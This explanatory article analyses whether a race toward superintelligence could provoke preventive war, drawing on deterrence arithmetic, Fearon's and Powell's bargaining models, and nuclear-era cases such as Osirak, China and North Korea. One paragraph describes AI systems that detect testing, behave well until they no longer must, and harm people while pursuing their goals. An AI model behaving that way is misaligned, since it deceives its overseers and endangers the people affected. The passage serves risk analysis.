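# Preventive war against an AI rival: first strikes, deterrence and spite

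## Preventive war, the AI race and deterrence: the basic ideas

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position to fight later. The usual cause is a rival whose power is growing through faster economic growth, a military build-up or a new weapon. Scholars of international relations and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask whether AI could lead to such a war. Most of them have the United States and China in mind.

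In the basic scenario, a state's spies report that a rival may be months away from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The spies may be wrong, and nobody knows what the rival would do with such a system or whether the rival could control it. The state can wait and see, race to finish first, bargain by offering to hold back if the rival does the same, or attack the rival's project by means that range from a computer virus to a full war.

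Some people defend waiting, though it sounds reckless. The political scientist Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that China might be content to let the United States develop artificial general intelligence first, steal what it can of the research, and then put the technology to better use. Racing can fail, and it gives the rival the same reason to be afraid. Bargaining is hard because a state that will be much stronger next year cannot bind itself to keep this year's promises, which is known as the commitment problem. Attacking a nuclear-armed state may provoke nuclear retaliation.

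### Prevention and preemption

A preemptive attack is an attack that a state begins because it believes the other side is about to strike and wants to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its odds to be worse if it fights later. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war, since no Iraqi attack was imminent and the United States went to war over weapons that Iraq might one day use or pass on.

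Preventive attack is the wider class, covering any use of force, sabotage or cyberattack, up to full war, by which a state tries to halt a rival's progress before that progress becomes a threat. For example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in a single raid in 1981, and no war followed. For AI, Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, AI models and the people who work on them. It lists missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination among the possible means.

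Governments and commentators often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive", and the mistake matters because preemption has a better reputation. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy used "preemptive" for preventive action against terrorists and rogue states. Mateusz, an analyst writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, likewise describes a "pre-emptive military strike" by China on a United States that is about to obtain a dominating AI. On the usual definitions that strike would be preventive, because the United States in the example is not about to attack.

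International law is stricter with preventive war than with preemption. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers read those words literally. Others hold that an older customary right still allows a state to strike first when an attack is imminent and force is the last resort. Preventive war normally fails even that test, which preemption can pass. After the Osirak raid, some scholars proposed a looser rule that would let a state act when it was about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, even if the threat was years away. That rule would fit an AI race fairly well, but it has not won general acceptance. Most legal scholars have also denied that the size of the feared harm changes what is lawful, so a state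 would have a weak legal defence if it argued that superintelligence would be worse than a bomb.

The moral reasoning is similar. A preemptive attack responds to something the other side is already doing, while a preventive attack kills people over what their government might do later. It also makes certain a war that might never have come. The forecast behind it may be mistaken, as it was with Iraq, which turned out to have no large stock of chemical or biological weapons and no substantial nuclear programme. A general rule allowing attacks on rising powers would also permit many wars, since some state is nearly always rising.

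### What a state might fear from a rival's AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that is good at AI research can help build a better AI, which is then better at the research, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call a fast version of this an intelligence explosion, and it is the main reason people think a lead of a few months could matter.

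The leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, whatever they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Mueller sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect from AI into four groups: weapons and cyberattacks that nobody can defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

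It is uncertain whether any AI could deliver this. Mateusz observes that the United States did not get what it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents, and that China today is a much harder case. The argument has some force, though an enthusiast would answer that superintelligence is supposed to be a different kind of lead. The answer may matter less for the risk of war than one would expect because, as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe. A government could start a war over an advantage that its rival was never going to have.

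An attack could stem from fear that the rival will use its superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or from fear that the rival will lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues explain the second fear. Developers train AI systems by rewarding their behavior, which leaves the reasons for that behavior largely unknown, and the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them. A system could therefore behave well until it no longer had to. It might then harm people without hating them, by pursuing a goal that used up resources they need.

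Fear of domination and fear of losing control of AI call for different remedies. A state that fears only domination can hope to be safe by winning the race. Winning helps much less against loss of control, since the state's own laboratory could lose control too, and haste makes that more likely by leaving less time for safety work. A rival could in principle calm the fear of domination by showing that it means no harm, but this would not reassure a state worried that the rival does not understand what it is building.

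As of December 2026, Chinese AI companies are a few months behind American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best public model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, at 368 points on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Kimi was the best model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. The comparison leaves out the models that laboratories in either country keep private, which matter most to a government worried about a secret breakthrough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average gap between open and closed models, about four months, from the research group Epoch AI. A scholar whom Chan and Castillo (2026) interviewed in *As the world debates the risks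 of AI* called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could widen to as much as nine months as Washington tightens its controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add that part of China's capability derives from American models and smuggled chips. If they are right, China's speed depends partly on America's, and an American slowdown of three months would not necessarily let China catch up.

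### Deterrence

To deter someone is to discourage an act by changing what they expect to come of it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make it costly. A little notation shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an attack stops the rival's project, *B* the benefit to the attacker of stopping it, *C* the cost of mounting the attack, *q* the chance that the victim retaliates, and *R* the harm that retaliation would do. Compared with leaving the rival alone, attacking pays when

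*pB* > *C* + *qR*.

If *B* = 100, *p* = 0.3, *C* = 5, *q* = 0.5 and *R* = 40, the left side is 30 and the right side is 25, so the attacker expects to gain by attacking. If the victim moves its data centres underground and keeps copies of its models elsewhere, *p* might fall to 0.2. The left side would then be 20, so denial would deter the attack. If the victim instead persuades the attacker that retaliation is more likely, raising *q* to 0.7, the right side rises to 33, above the original 30, and the threat of punishment deters the attack.

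The formula also shows where each method is weak. A cyberattack may cost very little, and if the victim cannot tell who did it, *q* is close to zero. Even a small chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile. Mueller argues that denial works badly against attacks that are nearly free, and that the difficulty of attribution is a serious problem for punishment. Attribution is easier after a missile strike on a data centre, since the victim would know very quickly whom to blame.

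Nuclear weapons make *R* enormous. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered an attack. A state can count on one only if enough of its weapons would survive, which is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither can gain by starting a nuclear war.

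Deterrence depends on a state's weapons surviving a first strike and on its will to use them. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not stop weapons from surviving, because a defender can always add decoys, change its routines or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Other analysts are less sure. The will to use the weapons matters because a threat is credible only if the other side believes it would be carried out. A state that has already lost its cities has little reason to destroy someone else's, unless it is motivated by revenge or by spite, which is a willingness to accept a loss in order to make another worse off.

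An AI race also affects *B*. Mutual assured destruction deters an attacker only if nothing it could win, or avoid losing, is worth its own ruin. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence permanently might accept ruin to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war.

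In the examples so far, the leader in the race uses deterrence to protect its project. The state that is behind can also use deterrence, by threatening to attack unless the leader stops. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed version of this in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance instead of going to war over it.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can explain why two states might race even though both would rather not. It gives each player a payoff for every outcome, a number representing how much the player values that outcome. In the table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

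| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

To press on here means to defect by continuing towards superintelligence, openly or in secret, when the other side is holding back or has agreed to. If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by pressing on. So A does better to press on whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore press on and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by holding back. This pair of choices is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. A game with this pattern of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma.

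The table leaves out the option of attacking. A believable threat to attack a defector would lower the payoff of 4 that each side expects from pressing on while its rival holds back. If that payoff fell below 3, each side would do better to hold back when its rival does.

The payoffs are open to dispute because they depend on the two fears. Scoring a solitary win as 4 assumes that a state which builds superintelligence alone gets to enjoy it. If its leaders think they might well lose control of it, they may prefer mutual restraint to a solitary win, and the 4s and 3s then swap places. Mutual restraint is now worth 4 to each side and becomes an equilibrium, because neither side gains by leaving it. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, since a state that expects the other to race gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. If the numbers are treated as amounts and not just rankings,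 A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

Each side's choice then depends mostly on what it believes about the other, and the evidence about China is mixed. Chan and Castillo describe both countries as racing to develop more powerful models. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor much public sign that China is trying to get there first. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell some of its advanced H200 chips to Chinese buyers. These accounts are compatible, since companies can compete hard over the next model while their governments have no plan to dominate the world with it. But in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Mateusz warns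 that such a programme could set off the Chinese effort it was supposed to answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would press on with or without the American programme, but with the payoffs swapped, the programme could start the race.

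## Why a state that expects to fall behind might fight now

### Fearon's puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that know roughly how a war would end could both do better by agreeing on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called the fact that wars still happen the central puzzle about war. His approach to it, the bargaining model of war, underlies much of the recent work on whether AI could cause a war.

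In Fearon's illustration, two players can agree on how to split $100, or they can fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. It is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, so both prefer any split that gives them more than $30 each. A peaceful deal lets them share the $40 they would lose by fighting.

Both players still do better to make a deal when one is stronger. If one player had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other. The stronger player would then demand a bigger share, and the weaker one would do better to grant it. An explanation of why a state went to war therefore has to show why it could not have got the same thing with smaller losses by threatening, as well as that it was strong or expected to gain more than it lost.

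Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states fail to reach the bargain. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. If both players feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Something like this happened in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed account of Japan's plans would have helped them defeat those plans.

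The other way is the commitment problem, which can block a deal even when the two sides agree about everything, including who would win.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that when states fight over a stake that cannot be divided, the cause is again the commitment problem. World domination through AI might be such a stake, since only one state can have it. Two states that each have an even chance of winning a war could toss a coin for the prize and avoid the destruction of fighting. They don't, because the loser of the toss would not honour the result.

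### How a coming shift in power breaks the bargain

Suppose one of two states is rising, but the other is still strong enough to attack it. The rising state has good reason to offer concessions to prevent an attack while it is weak. It can make some concessions immediately but can only promise later ones, and by then it will be strong enough to break its promises, which no court or police force can enforce. The declining state can foresee this, and it attacks if the immediate concessions don't make up for what it expects to lose later.

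In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other state is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Neither state has to be unusually greedy or misunderstand the other, because the shift in power itself tempts the rising state to break any promise not to demand more later.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders were afraid of Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to reassure them by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise would not have been credible. Fearon does not claim that this reasoning alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but fear of decline made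 them more willing to risk a Russian refusal.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive action by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. If Fearon is right, sincere intentions will not be enough, because any government with overwhelming AI would be tempted to press its advantage, and governments change. The leading state would have to give up or limit some of its power. European states once followed a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. The leading state in AI could offer its rival chips or access to the same models, although a suspicious leading state would worry that the rival might use them to overtake it.

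### A worked example

A numerical example illustrates how large a shift has to be. Two states dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 in every period. Both value a benefit next period at nine-tenths of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war gets everything from then on, and the loser gets nothing. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, and fighting would reduce its benefit by 1 whether it won or lost, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

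The rising state can now offer at most the whole of this period's benefit, which is 1. From the next period, as in Fearon's model, it makes all the demands and takes as much as it can without provoking a war. This leaves the declining state with exactly what it could get by fighting then. So peace is worth at most 1 plus 0.9 times next period's war value to the declining state.

If the declining state's chance of winning is going to fall to 0.45, its war value next period will be 3.5. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, and the state accepts it. If the chance is going to fall to 0.4, its war value will be 3 and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The state fights. With *w* for its chance of winning now, *w*′ for its chance next period and *c* for the cost of war, it attacks when

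10*w* − *c* > 1 + 0.9(10*w*′ − *c*).

With these numbers, the threshold is a *w*′ of about 0.43. War would still leave both sides worse off than an equal split that lasted forever. If the rising state's costs are also 1, each side would get 5 from that split but expects only 4 from fighting. However, the rising state cannot commit to an equal split.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.45 next period and to 0.4 the period after. Today the state can get 4 from war or up to 4.15 from peace, so it waits. Next period it can get 3.5 from war or up to 3.7 from peace, so it waits again. The same ten-point loss caused a war when it came all at once, but it doesn't here because the rising state has an extra period in which to make concessions.

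Powell generalised this. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far within one period that the rising state gains more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. He found the same pattern in coups, in long civil wars and in preemptive attacks, where a state that keeps talking gives the other side the advantage of striking first. The pattern can also arise when the disputed thing is a source of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, and advanced chips might be a modern case, since a state that gives way over them this year bargains from a weaker position next year.

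His version is more favourable to peace than Fearon's, because the declining state makes the offers and so keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding a later war. Suppose the rising state in the example also loses 1 if it fights. When its chance of winning has risen to 0.6, it can get 5 by fighting, which leaves 5 for the declining state instead of 3. Peace today is then worth up to 5.5 to the declining state, which no longer wants to fight. It would want to fight only if its chance of winning were going to drop below about 0.23. Whether a moderate shift leads to war therefore depends on which side will have more bargaining power in later negotiations, which is hard to know. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to zero, both versions lead to war, provided that the losses from fighting are small.

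Powell also works out the case in which war destroys a fixed fraction of what the two states are fighting over and both care a great deal about the future. If war destroys a tenth of the stake, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of victory is enough to cause war. If it destroys a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, since the chance of victory cannot move by more than 100 points. Because nuclear war would be so destructive, this result would largely rule out preventive war between two nuclear powers if losing the stake were the worst that could happen to the declining state.

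### When the rival may gain total dominance

The fear is that superintelligence could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, so that the other state's chance of winning a war would drop to zero. How this changes the example depends on how bad life under such a rival would be.

Suppose first that being dominated is worth 0 to the state. Peace is then worth at most 1, the value the state can enjoy this period. War today is worth 5 minus the losses from fighting, so the state fights only if those losses are less than 4. That is well under half the value of the whole stake, and the losses from a war with a nuclear power would almost certainly be greater.

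But a government might think being dominated much worse than getting nothing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that the United States or China might fear economic, technological and military subjugation by a rival on the verge of superintelligence. If the state values subjugation at −10, as bad as owning the whole stake would be good, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and the state will fight at any cost below 13. This assumes that losing a war today is worth 0, perhaps because the rival does not yet have the means to rule over it. If a lost war would bring the same subjugation at once, war is worth 0 minus its cost, and the state will fight only if that cost is below 8.

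A war cost of 50 represents nuclear retaliation that would ruin the country several times over. This is far above the ceiling of 13, so the state would attack only if it rated domination at worse than about −51. Some people talk as if they rated it that low, but a government would have to act on that belief while its own cities were still intact.

Expecting a rival to dominate through AI therefore gives a state a reason to attack, and the damage from nuclear war gives it a reason not to. Uncertainty weakens both reasons. The ceiling of 13 on the war damage a state would accept applies only if it is certain its rival will achieve dominance. If it thinks the chance is one in five, and that otherwise it will keep half the stake, worth 5, the ceiling drops to a fifth of 13, or 2.6. A state in real doubt about what AI can do has little reason to fight even a war that would do it little damage.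 The expected damage from war shrinks in the same way when retaliation is doubtful. If the chance of retaliation is one in five, damage of 50 counts as only 10. That is below 13, so a state certain it will be subjugated would attack.

A government is dangerous when it is very sure of what its rival's AI will do and fairly sure that its own attack will go unpunished. One person could hold both beliefs, since someone who expects AI to have extraordinary powers may also expect it to disarm the enemy. But the state that is behind is less likely to have an AI that could do this.

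### Striking on suspicion, and striking late

The declining state in the example knows exactly how power will shift. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a shift that results from a decision to arm, which the other side may not see. If the rival is certain to see the decision, the threat of preventive war deters the government from arming, and there is no war. If the arms programme might stay hidden, the government may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

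Even a weak suspicion that a rival is secretly arming can be enough for a state to attack. Suppose war reduces the state's payoff by 1, so that attacking is worth 4. Peace is worth 5 if the rival is not secretly arming, and at most 1 if it is, because the rival would then take everything next period. The state does better by attacking once it puts the chance of secret arming above one in four. If the true chance is roughly one in four, most such wars will be mistakes, because the rival was not secretly arming. The more war reduces the payoff, the surer the state must be. If the reduction is 3, it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure, and if it is 4, it does not attack at all.

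In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) argue that a state watching a rival's weapons programme prefers to wait, because war is expensive and the programme may fail on its own. It attacks when the rival seems about to succeed. In their model the programme has two stages, and the watching state gets only occasional reports about which one it has reached. The state attacks if a report places the programme in the second stage, relaxes if a report places it in the first, and grows more worried when no report comes.

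Suppose a programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of passing the first stage, and after that a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon. By their formula, a watcher that has heard no news should put the chance that the programme is in the second stage at 18 per cent after one year, 43 per cent after three and 59 per cent after five. If the expected losses from war are low enough, the watcher eventually attacks because it has heard nothing for too long, even though the programme may never have passed the first stage.

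The record of nuclear programmes partly fits this argument. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases and found preventive attacks in about 6 per cent of those where intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9 per cent where success seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. Both attack rates are based on small numbers of attacks. Governments appear to consider attacking a rival that is close to success far more often than they carry out an attack.

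In this model, better spying helps a state catch a rival's programme that is nearly finished. But it also shows when a programme has made little progress, and a state reassured by this may not be watching when the breakthrough comes.

Bas and Coe also find that states are most likely to reach a deal to stop a weapons programme either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, and it holds because breaking it would bring immediate conflict, not just sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later will turn down a modest one now.

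### How well the models fit AI

These models of hidden arming and late strikes suit nuclear weapons, which a government builds on purpose and either has or does not have. AI differs in some ways that raise the risk of war and others that lower it.

AI progress has been gradual so far, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes its pace as steady. If that continues, power might shift in many small steps, each leaving time for a new bargain, as in the two-step version of the example. Steady progress also leaves no obvious moment to attack. A state that waits until its rival is about to succeed needs some idea of what success would look like, and AI has no equivalent of a first nuclear test to mark it.

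Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons to expect sharper shifts. It is about war between AI systems and people, but it uses Fearon's model, and much of its argument also applies to war between two states. Steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in what a system can do, and an intelligence explosion would be more abrupt still. Military power could also jump while the technology improves smoothly. For example, a small gain in sensing might let a state track all of its rival's submarines for the first time. The jump in military power is what matters for the risk of war, and a benchmark score would not reveal it.

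AI is also mostly civilian. Debs and Monteiro separate shifts in power that come from economic growth from those that come from a decision to arm, and they find that the threat of war can deter the decision to arm. AI involves both. Companies build the leading models to sell them, and the same data centres could serve banks or a weapons laboratory. A government that held back its AI companies to calm a rival would give up income as well as arms, so it would take a greater threat to make it do so. A threat might work better against something narrower, such as a state-run crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because a government could give that up and still have an AI industry.

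The hardest assumption to judge is how much rivals can see of each other's AI programmes. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and anyone can test a model that a company has released, but neither reveals what a laboratory is keeping secret. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are also hard to measure, so even a spy with full access to a system might misjudge it. This is close to the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect states to attack on suspicion, and long silences could be as alarming as they are in Bas and Coe's model. Yet poor visibility also makes an attack less useful, because the attacker will struggle to decide what to hit and may not know afterwards whether the attack worked.

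If the fear is groundless, the two sides can reduce it by showing each other more. But more knowledge can also make war more likely, and Powell points to Britain in 1939 as an example. Britain had made repeated concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became ready to fight as it grew more certain that nothing acceptable would satisfy him. Similarly, an inspector who confirmed that a rival was three months from superintelligence would not reassure the state that feared it.

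Writers who start from similar theory reach different estimates of the risk of war, because the theory gives the conditions for war but doesn't predict how fast AI will advance or what a government will believe about it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's two causes to a race for superintelligence, finds a significant risk and attributes most of it to the commitment problem. Burdette and Demelash (2025), by contrast, judge the probability to be low in absolute terms in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

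### Do leaders calculate like this?

Leaders get angry, believe their own propaganda and listen to people who agree with them. They don't decide on war by multiplying a discount factor by a probability of victory. Fearon accepts much of this. If leaders reasoned as the theory of private information suggests, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes convince them that it is stronger than they thought and that they are less likely to win. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. He also found no leaders in July 1914 who thought the advantage of striking first made war inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed.

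He replies that we need the rational case to see what the irrational causes add. If leaders missed an available bargain, their errors explain the war, but if no promise could have held, wiser leaders might have fought too. The commitment problem also requires little calculation. A leader only has to believe that things will be worse later and that the other side's promises will not last, and people who have never heard of game theory think this way all the time. The objection does apply to the estimates leaders start from. A leader who is in a panic about AI, or who trusts a general's assurance that the enemy will not be able to hit back, will base an otherwise sensible calculation on wrong estimates.

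Another objection is that the people who decide whether a state fights have interests of their own. Powell shows how this can produce a war that is bad for the country. Suppose a country is in a dispute over something worth 100 and would get 50 from a peaceful settlement. A war would destroy 10 and give the country an even chance of winning the remaining 90, worth 45 on average, so the country should settle. But suppose also that the ruling faction takes nine-tenths of whatever the country has while it is in office and one-tenth when it is out. It expects a 40 per cent chance of staying in office after a settlement and 80 per cent after a victory. The settlement is then worth 21 to the faction and the war about 33. The opposition would gain by paying the faction to keep the peace, but the faction cannot trust it to keep paying once it is in power.

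The same reasoning can also favor peace. A leader who expects to lose office or die in a nuclear exchange has a personal reason to settle even when war and peace would serve the country about equally well, though one who expects to be blamed for losing the AI race has a reason to gamble on war.

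## What states did when a rival was close to the atomic bomb

Since 1945, several governments have had to decide whether to use force to stop a hostile state that was close to building an atomic bomb. They considered attacking much more often than they attacked. Their decisions are the nearest thing we have to evidence about how a state would treat a rival close to building superintelligence.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

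The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American leaders knew that their monopoly would end, and some people wanted to use it while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

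The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In November 1948 he said the choice was between submission and war "before she has the atom" (quoted years later in Time magazine). Scholars still disagree about what he meant. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, holds that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, thinks Russell did support a form of preventive war, though he apparently did not expect the threat to lead to fighting. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, reads Russell's position as simply a call for preventive war. Russell denied for a time that he had ever held such a view, but when a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely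 true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996).

In practice the two positions are close. An ultimatum avoids war only if the other side gives way, which it has little reason to do unless it believes that war will follow a refusal. Anyone who issues an ultimatum therefore has to decide what to do if it fails, and Russell's words in 1948 suggest that he would have chosen war.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the American military, reportedly said in 1950 that if it made sense to bomb the Russians tomorrow, it made sense to bomb them today. By then the United States had lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, though the Soviet Union could still do it little nuclear damage.

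President Truman never came close to taking this advice. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, too few to stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe in reply. Truman also objected on principle, and said in a 1950 radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not democracies. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. It came the next month, so a government waiting until the last moment to strike would have been too late.

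### China, 1961–1964 and 1969

President Kennedy came closer to a preventive attack. Documents described by the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified records, show that he and his top advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations against China's nuclear programme. His aides and the CIA also discussed an attack with senior officials from Taiwan. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 an American envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

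Some officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter much. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in an October 1963 study that China wanted the bomb largely to deter attacks on its own territory. He thought American policy in Asia could stay as it was, because the United States would still be able to destroy China without China being able to do the same to it. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. The title probably overstates Johnson's influence, because his superiors went on discussing an attack for almost another year.

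Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that in September 1964 the senior advisers of Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear plants and preferred to let the Chinese test go ahead. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack based on their analysis might have concentrated on the wrong plants. Kennedy had feared that a nuclear China would be much more aggressive, but in 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations.

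By 1969 China had carried out eight nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union was considering an attack. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island in March. According to a passage reprinted in National Review, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat, asked an American official that summer how Washington would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear sites. He got no encouragement. Chinese leaders learned of such inquiries and took them seriously. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), they put their nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in the country's history, and by October they had left Beijing. The two countries then reopened talks on the border.

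It is hard to tell whether Moscow meant its threat against China. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American officials at the time could only speculate. The Soviets may have wanted to frighten China into negotiating, in which case they succeeded without firing a missile. China's few weapons could not have reached Moscow but might have hit cities in the Soviet Far East. Soviet leaders also had to consider a long land war and Washington's disapproval, so we cannot conclude that China's bomb alone held them back.

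### North Korea, 1994

In the spring of 1994 North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and began to take out fuel rods. Sigal, in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, writes that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and he thinks the United States nearly went to war that June. Defense Secretary William Perry and his commanders went over a plan for a surprise attack on the reactor. Time seemed short because, as Ash Carter and Perry explain in *The Crisis Last Time*, North Korea could move the plutonium anywhere once it had extracted it.

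President Clinton held back from attacking North Korea, partly because he had seen what he called "a sobering estimate" of the harm a war would do. North Korea had hundreds of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* reports that Pentagon planners expected a second Korean war to kill or wound as many as a million people. It was also unclear whether an attack would work. The political scientist Michael Mazarr, whose argument appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, pointed out that the plutonium North Korea had allegedly already taken would fit inside a football, and that nobody in Washington knew where it was.

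Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and negotiated the outline of the Agreed Framework, a deal that froze plutonium production at Yongbyon. It broke down after about eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. American intelligence thought in the mid-1990s that North Korea might already have one or two crude weapons, but the artillery seems to have mattered more to Clinton.

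### The raids on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid by saying Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was in no position to retaliate because it was already at war with Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor the year before.

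In 2007 Israel found that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been easy for his air force, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September and kept quiet about it, which allowed Syria's government to avoid retaliating. Syria bulldozed what was left, and few governments complained.

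Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site, and that neither was on the verge of building a bomb. Israel had also fought both in earlier wars. These conditions were about as favourable for an attack as they could be.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

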